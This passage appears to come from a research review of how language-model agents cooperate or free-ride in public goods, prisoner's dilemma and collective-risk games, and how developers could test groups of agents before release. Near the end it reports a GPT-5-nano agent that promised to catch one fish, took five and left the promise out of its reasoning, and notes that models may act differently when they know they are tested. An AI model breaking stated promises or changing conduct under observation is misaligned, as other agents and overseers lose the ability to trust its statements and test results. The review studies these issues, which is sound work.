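The Claude row is the only one that compares a single model with its reasoning switched off and on, and it has the smallest drop, at 6 percentage points. The models in the other rows may also differ in much else about their training. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the decision in steps. With 15 steps, its contributions fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and one list ended with a step to "ensure self-interest", so part of the drop may come from a goal that was not in the original prompt.

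In a single round, a player always earns more by keeping its unit, so a model that thinks carefully about its own payoff should defect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating often earns more, and self-critique made ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperate more in that game. Both fit the idea that extra thought moves a model towards the choice with the highest payoff for itself.

Li and Shirado then tested every mix of GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four over ten rounds. They didn't tell the agents that the game would repeat, only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups earned more than five times as much as all-o1 groups. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at about 58% and fell below 50%, because the GPT-4o agents' cooperation fell by more than the o1 agents' cooperation rose. Each additional o1 agent lowered the group's earnings. But o1 earned more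 than GPT-4o within a mixed group, so a user who compared the two there would pick the model that makes groups earn less.

### When defecting breaks a moral rule

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested whether an explicit moral reason changes these choices. They had nine models play two-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In one story, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the others, defecting means violating users' privacy or selling a polluting product. The prompts set no goal, and in some runs the game ended early if the agent earned too little.

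Every model cooperated more with a moral story than without one, but the rates ranged from 7.9% for Qwen3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o mini. The three reasoning models averaged 23%, compared with 50% for the other six, but their ranges overlapped. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason, cooperated 23% of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini reached 47%, about the same as Llama 3.3 70B.

In the main experiment, the partner was a program that always cooperated or always defected, whatever the agent did, so defecting earned more in every round. Qwen3-235B's low rate gave it 91.5% of the available payoff, compared with 24.4% for GPT-4o mini. The rates therefore measure how much a model gives up for a moral reason, and are weak evidence of whether it would sustain cooperation with a partner that responds to its actions.

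Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompts also don't specify what an agent should aim for, which affects how to interpret their results. If o1-mini free-rides under such a prompt, it has in effect chosen a selfish aim by default. Willis and colleagues specify the aim in their prompts, so their results show how well the model pursues it. A model that free-rides by default could still, when asked for a selfish strategy, write one that cooperates when doing so increases its own payoff.

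### Group size or retaliation

Newer models cooperate well in pairs when the partner responds. Zúñiga Bolívar's replication of the two-player tournament found no general decline. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of models over 20 rounds. Average cooperation rates ranged from 43% (GPT-4o) to 57% (Claude 3.5) in the older generation, and from 52% (Gemini 3) to 57% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) in the newer one, with GPT-5.2 in between.

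The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner, which rewards cooperation and forgives some defections. They cooperated only 18% of the time with an extortionate partner, which cooperates just enough to keep the other player cooperating while taking the larger share. In another of de Melo and colleagues' games, where cooperating is always best for each player, the older models cooperated about 60% of the time and the newer ones always did. So the newer models seem to recognise better when cooperation benefits them. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the two generations differ in much more than reasoning. The newer models still did better in this game when they had less time to think, which suggests that training accounts for part of the improvement.

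The models also differed in the last round. With a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, while Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and expressions.

Group size cannot fully explain why these results look so much better than those for o1 and DeepSeek-R1, because reasoning models also defected against a single partner in Backmann and colleagues' games. The difference more likely depends on whether defecting has consequences. It had none against a fixed program or in a single round, but it does against a partner that responds. Being able to punish defectors is not always enough to make models cooperate, though. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, members of one group could fine a particular free rider, but exploiters could avoid retaliation by not joining that group, and o1-mini joined it only 28% of the time.

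Group size probably still matters, because larger groups weaken retaliation. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments with recent models, repetition helped much less in the three-player public goods game than it did on average across their games. If better reasoning makes a selfish agent respond more accurately to its incentives, it should help in pairs and small groups. In a group of 256, where one agent's contribution rarely changes the outcome, it could make outcomes worse. No experiment has tested this by giving the same newer models the same instructions in small and large groups.

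### Results on stronger models

The May study used small, cheap models at low reasoning effort, so it is a poor test of whether reasoning harms groups. Live play offers some evidence on later models, but only in groups of five or six.

Huynh and colleagues, in their collective-risk game, gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to collect 120 units in a shared pool. If the pool falls short, the players lose everything they kept with a stated probability. Most models contributed a fair share of 20 units by default, even when there was no risk and contributing was pointless. The next table gives average contributions when the prompt said that only the agent's own payoff mattered:

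| Model | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Three of the five models therefore contributed their share at high risk despite a selfish instruction. At 10% risk, a group does best if nobody contributes, because each player then keeps 36 units on average instead of 20. GPT-5.6 Luna came closer to contributing nothing than Claude or Gemini did, and its players would keep about 29 units each on average if all their groups missed the target. Less cooperation was better for the group at this risk level, so a fall in cooperation between model generations does not always reduce welfare.

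*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes the strongest models tested in groups. Among them are Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which are far more capable than the models in the February and May studies, though not their makers' best. Teams of five agents collect apples on a map over five trials of up to 400 steps. In one game, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and in the other, they grow back only while other apples remain nearby. The agents have to discover many of the rules themselves, cannot talk, and see only their own rewards.

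Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games and was also among the most cooperative models, sharing the cleaning most widely. GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna cleaned less in later trials and earned less. In the second game, every team eventually ate the last apple. Opus 5.5's teams made the orchard last much longer than the others did, until most of the agents concluded that their teammates would take any apples they left. Guo and colleagues gave no agent an exploitative attitude and ran each model on only three maps, so these results are only indirect evidence about the February claim.

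One Opus 5.5 agent also played in a team with four other models. It kept cleaning the river when two of the others had almost stopped, and the team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Opus 5.5 team. The Opus 5.5 agent earned far less than it did among copies of itself. In the orchard, it stopped holding back and wrote in its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." The apples ran out as quickly as for teams of the weaker models.

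## How developers could use these tests before release

Willis and colleagues released their code so that developers could test groups of a model's agents before release. The developer has the model write two sets of strategies as programs, one collective and one selfish, screens the programs, and runs every mix at several group sizes. The developer then compares each group's total payoff with the lowest and highest totals possible in that game. The tests need only ordinary requests to the model, so a company that builds an assistant on another company's model could run them too.

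### Screening the strategies

A program written by a model can do more than return a move, so the developer should check it before running it. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes a suitable check that rejects any program that tries to evaluate arbitrary code, open files or use the network, followed by a short trial run. If the program fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. The model could change the strategy while fixing the error, so it seems safer to have it translate the original description of the strategy again, as Willis and colleagues do.

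Developers can easily find some faults by reading the strategies. In the February version of the collective-risk game, GPT-5 Mini's groups of 16 or more did extremely badly, partly because some of its strategies followed a rota, such as one in which even-numbered players cooperate in even rounds. The prompt had ruled out such schedules, and the other players could not know about them. When someone missed a turn, these strategies typically defected to punish the group.

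Reading the strategies can also reveal rules that the sweep never triggers. In the public goods game, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's typical collective strategy contributes regardless of what the others do if the multiplier is at least the group size minus one. With a multiplier of 2, that applies to groups of three, where a selfish player could free-ride in every round. The sweep would miss this because its smallest groups have four players.

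Nobody will read all the programs, because there are too many lines of code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) includes a benchmark of 239 coded strategies that average 76 lines each. At that length, one model's 1,024 strategies for a single game would come to about 78,000 lines. In the benchmark, language models read each program and predict whether it will cooperate in every round with a player who always cooperates. Running the program is a more reliable way to find out, but a model could search the code for rotas and other known faults and flag suspicious programs for a person to read.

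The strategies may also be weaker than those a real product would use, because the models write them at low effort and never try them out. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents each had two hours to write a policy for a cooperative game, and could run and improve it before submitting it. A developer that sells a coding agent should probably let the agent run and improve its strategies in these tests too, since users could do the same. Spending two hours on each of 1,024 strategies would take 2,048 hours of computer time, so the developer may need to test fewer.

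### What counts as a pass

At minimum, welfare should be good when most strategies are collective. Ideally, it should decline gradually as exploitative strategies replace collective ones. Willis and colleagues set no numbers for either standard, so the developer has to choose them.

In the public goods game, developers can compare a group's efficiency with its share of collective members. The two are equal if collective members always contribute and selfish ones never do. If efficiency is higher, some selfish members must be contributing, and if it is lower, some collective members must be failing to contribute. With GPT-5.4 Mini's typical pair in a group of ten, efficiency is 94% when the collective share is 60%, but only 2% when the share is 40%.

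All three May models met the minimum standard in the public goods game, but Gemini's groups of 64 failed it in the common-pool game. Passing in one game or at one group size doesn't show that a model will pass in another.

The ideal is harder to defend, because a model could meet it by letting exploiters take advantage of others. If collective members always contribute and selfish ones never do, efficiency declines steadily as exploiters replace contributors. But with four contributors in a group of ten, each contributor earns 16 units over 20 rounds and each exploiter earns 36. If all ten members contributed in eight rounds each, efficiency would be the same 40%, but everyone would earn 28. A sudden drop in efficiency can even be a good sign for the collective users, because it can mean their strategies have stopped contributing to the exploiters' earnings.

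Developers should therefore report average payoffs for each attitude beside the welfare curve. This takes almost no extra work, because the simulation already calculates every player's payoff. Developers can also use these averages to calculate what a selfish user would gain by switching to a collective agent. They would compare a selfish agent's payoff in one group with a collective agent's payoff in a group that has one more collective member. If the selfish strategies regularly miss a large gain, as GPT's typical one does when its group is one contributor short, they serve even selfish users poorly.

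An average can also hide large differences between groups with the same composition. The developer runs 200 groups for each composition and could easily report how many collapsed.

### Costs to people outside the group

Welfare efficiency includes only the players' payoffs, but overuse of a real service also harms its operator and other users. In March 2025, programs collecting training data for language models overloaded the code-hosting site SourceHut. Its status page lists 168.5 hours of downtime (SourceHut, 2025). That figure overstates the outage, because the countermeasures contained the problem and affected only the website, while API access and code transfers were meant to work normally.

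The countermeasures also affected legitimate users. SourceHut blocked several cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, so their legitimate customers had to ask for exceptions. It ended the incident by making logged-out visitors' browsers solve a small computational puzzle. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, SourceHut's founder, DeVault (2025), wrote that for months he had spent between 20% and 100% of his time each week fighting crawlers, and that the site had dozens of brief outages a week. In June 2026, crawlers got past the usual defences, and SourceHut (2026) disabled a large part of its web service to keep the rest running.

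A developer that expects its agents to use public services could subtract the harm they do to those services from the group's total. In other respects, the crawler case is only loosely analogous to the games. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a language model decided how fast to crawl. The host also bears most of the damage, so the crawlers' owners have less reason to hold back than players who share a loss. If one company ran most of the crawlers, there would be no dilemma among them.

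The case is more informative about evasion. According to DeVault, the requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, and none sent more than one request in any period SourceHut tried to measure. A limit or charge for each address would have had no effect.

### Testing more group sizes

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, show how much a test at a single group size can miss. In each interaction of their game, two agents each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers only its last five interactions. All the agents in a population use the same model, and nearly every population eventually settles on one word.

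The result became more predictable as the population grew. Given the words "White" and "African", GPT-4o agents settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and all runs with 1,000. The population size at which the result became certain ranged from two to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. With another pair of words, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred one, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

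Nobody can exploit anyone in this game, so these results don't show what would happen in a social dilemma, but they are a good reason to test more group sizes than the four in the sweep. Gemini's common-pool groups do well with four members and badly with 64, and a developer would want to know at what size the change happens. Flint and colleagues argue that researchers should stop assuming, without testing, that group size has little effect on cooperation, collusion or deception.

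### Exploiters and models from outside

All the exploiters in the sweep come from the model being tested, so if they are mild, its collective strategies will look robust. Scripted exploiters avoid this problem because every model faces the same behavior. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses scripted opponents for the same reason. The next table shows the difference for a group of ten over 20 rounds, with the remaining members using GPT-5.4 Mini's typical collective strategy.

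| Exploiters in the group | Welfare efficiency | Each collective copy earns | Each exploiter earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 typical GPT selfish copy | 98.5% | 39.4 | 42.4 |
| 1 constant defector | 90% | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| 5 typical GPT selfish copies | 92.5% | 37.0 | 40.0 |
| 5 constant defectors | 50% | 20.0 | 40.0 |

The collective strategy tolerates up to five agents that always defect, but with five, its users gain nothing by contributing. It appears to do very well when grouped with five copies of the model's own selfish strategy instead.

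A live exploiter that knows its opponent's strategy could do more damage than a scripted one. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had language models play two-player betting games against programs that other models had written. Scores ranged from 0 for the worst possible response to the program to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 when the prompt described the program's strategy, and 0.81 and 0.71 when it didn't. The older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way.

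In these betting games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the scores don't carry over directly to social dilemmas. But they suggest a drawback of written strategies. A developer can inspect a fixed program before release, but a capable opponent can also inspect it if it becomes public. The tests should include at least one strong live model that has read the collective strategies and tries to exploit them.

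Testing a model only with copies of itself can also miss failures that appear in groups mixing models from several companies. In their collective-risk game, Huynh and colleagues found that groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups did. The Gemini agents usually contributed exactly their fair share, which left no margin to make up for the Qwen agent, which often contributed nothing in the last round. Claude Haiku 4.5's groups contributed slightly more than necessary and coped with the same replacement.

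In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, cooperation in live single-model groups without communication or a manager ranged from 100% for Claude to 0% for Qwen. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed three frontier models in games where agents announce their moves. Only some models treated announcements as binding, and the resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. They conclude that developers need to test combinations of models before deployment.

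Developers cannot test every combination of agents in large groups. Three models with two attitudes each make six types of agent, which can form 126 groups of four but more than 11 million groups of 64. A developer could instead test its model with one rival model at a time, and then in groups with the mix of agents it expects on a real service.

### Whether written strategies predict live play

No published study seems to compare a model's written strategies with its own live play in the same game, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Willis and colleagues (2025) noticed that models wrote familiar game-theory strategies even when the prompt disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a story, and they suggest that agents will recognise real situations too. But the disguise changed the results considerably, so recognising the game doesn't guarantee the same behaviour.

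Flint and colleagues replaced live models with fixed rules and got closely matching results. They measured how likely a model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible memories, then used those probabilities to simulate large populations. This shows that a fixed rule can stand in for a live model in a simple game. However, they derived the rule from the model's own choices, whereas Willis and colleagues ask the model to design one, which is a different task.

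Huynh and colleagues asked models, in separate requests, whether contributing a fair share throughout or contributing nothing would earn more. The right answer depends on the risk. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually got it right, but they contributed nearly the same amount at low and high risk. A strategy written by one of these models might therefore respond to the risk even if the same model, acting as a live agent, would not.

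Economists have long compared the two methods in people by asking some participants to choose a full plan in advance and others to decide as they go. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) reports no significant difference in cooperation. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) studies six games in which players take turns choosing whether to end the game or continue. In two of them, people who planned in advance continued for significantly longer than those who decided move by move. If models behave similarly, developers will have to compare the methods separately for each game.

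Developers could test a model directly with a live version of the behavioural fingerprint. They would show the model each of the 5,461 histories in the four-player game, with its own earlier answers filled in, and ask for its next move. Testing one attitude this way would take 5,461 requests, less than three times the number needed to write 1,024 strategies. A few hundred randomly chosen histories would be enough for a rough comparison.

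Agents that can send messages need a live test in any case, because the written strategies cannot include promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a GPT-5-nano agent that said it would catch one fish and then took five, without mentioning the promise in its reasoning.

Models may also behave differently if they realise they are being tested. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) notes that this could make them more careful because of their safety training, or less restrained because nothing real is at stake. The prompts in the sweep openly describe a game, so developers should repeat part of the test with prompts like those their product uses.

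### Whether to build in a preference for the group

Willis and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to favor collective welfare, or tell them to do so in a default system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the user's own. They compare this to existing safeguards against misuse, which also limit what a user can get from a model. They have not tested the idea, but running the sweep with and without the change would be a natural way to do so.

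How much the user stands to lose depends heavily on what the preference is. With GPT-5.4 Mini's typical pair of strategies in a group of ten, a user who switches from the selfish to the collective strategy loses at most 2.4 units, but gains 16.2 if the switch saves the group. That seems a reasonable risk. If the other exploiters never cooperate, though, the same strategy can leave its user 16 units worse off than defecting would.

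Unconditional generosity is worse for the user. In Huynh and colleagues' game, Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its fair share by default. One Grok agent was enough for a group with five Qwen agents to reach the target in most games. But every other model earned more than Grok in shared groups, and most contributed less as the number of Grok agents rose. Customers who compared earnings would have good reason to stop using such a generous model.

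A default may also have little effect once users state what they want. When there was no risk and contributing was pointless, Claude Haiku 4.5 still contributed an average of 18 of its 40 units under a neutral prompt. After Huynh and colleagues added that only its own payoff mattered, it contributed 0.3. The user was better off, and nobody else lost anything. But an equally short instruction might remove a default that helps the group, so training may be more effective than a prompt.

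Whether a cooperative model loses customers depends on how users are grouped and whom they copy. In Willis and colleagues' groups of 64, selfish strategies took over. Huynh and colleagues simulated 30 agents that played in random groups of six and copied those who earned more. At moderate and high risk, this copying favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly its fair share. With only six agents in total, copying favored Qwen3-235B. At 90% risk, those groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the models were chosen at random. Gemini's advantage disappeared when agents reacted only weakly to payoffs, so developers cannot safely rely on it.

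Training a model to cooperate selectively would protect its users better than training it to cooperate unconditionally. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small Qwen model that cooperates with itself and with constant cooperators but defects against constant defectors. This strategy works in pairs, but in a public goods group a model can't defect against exploiters without also defecting against cooperators.

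A smaller change might be to make selfish strategies contribute in the first round or two, as many of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's do in the public goods game. This is consistent with the user's request for individual gain, lowers the user's payoff by at most about one unit a round, and can start cooperation that benefits the user. But GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies spread far more widely than Gemini's in groups of 64, so a developer that made this change would still be at a disadvantage in large groups unless its rivals did the same or the service charged agents for overuse.
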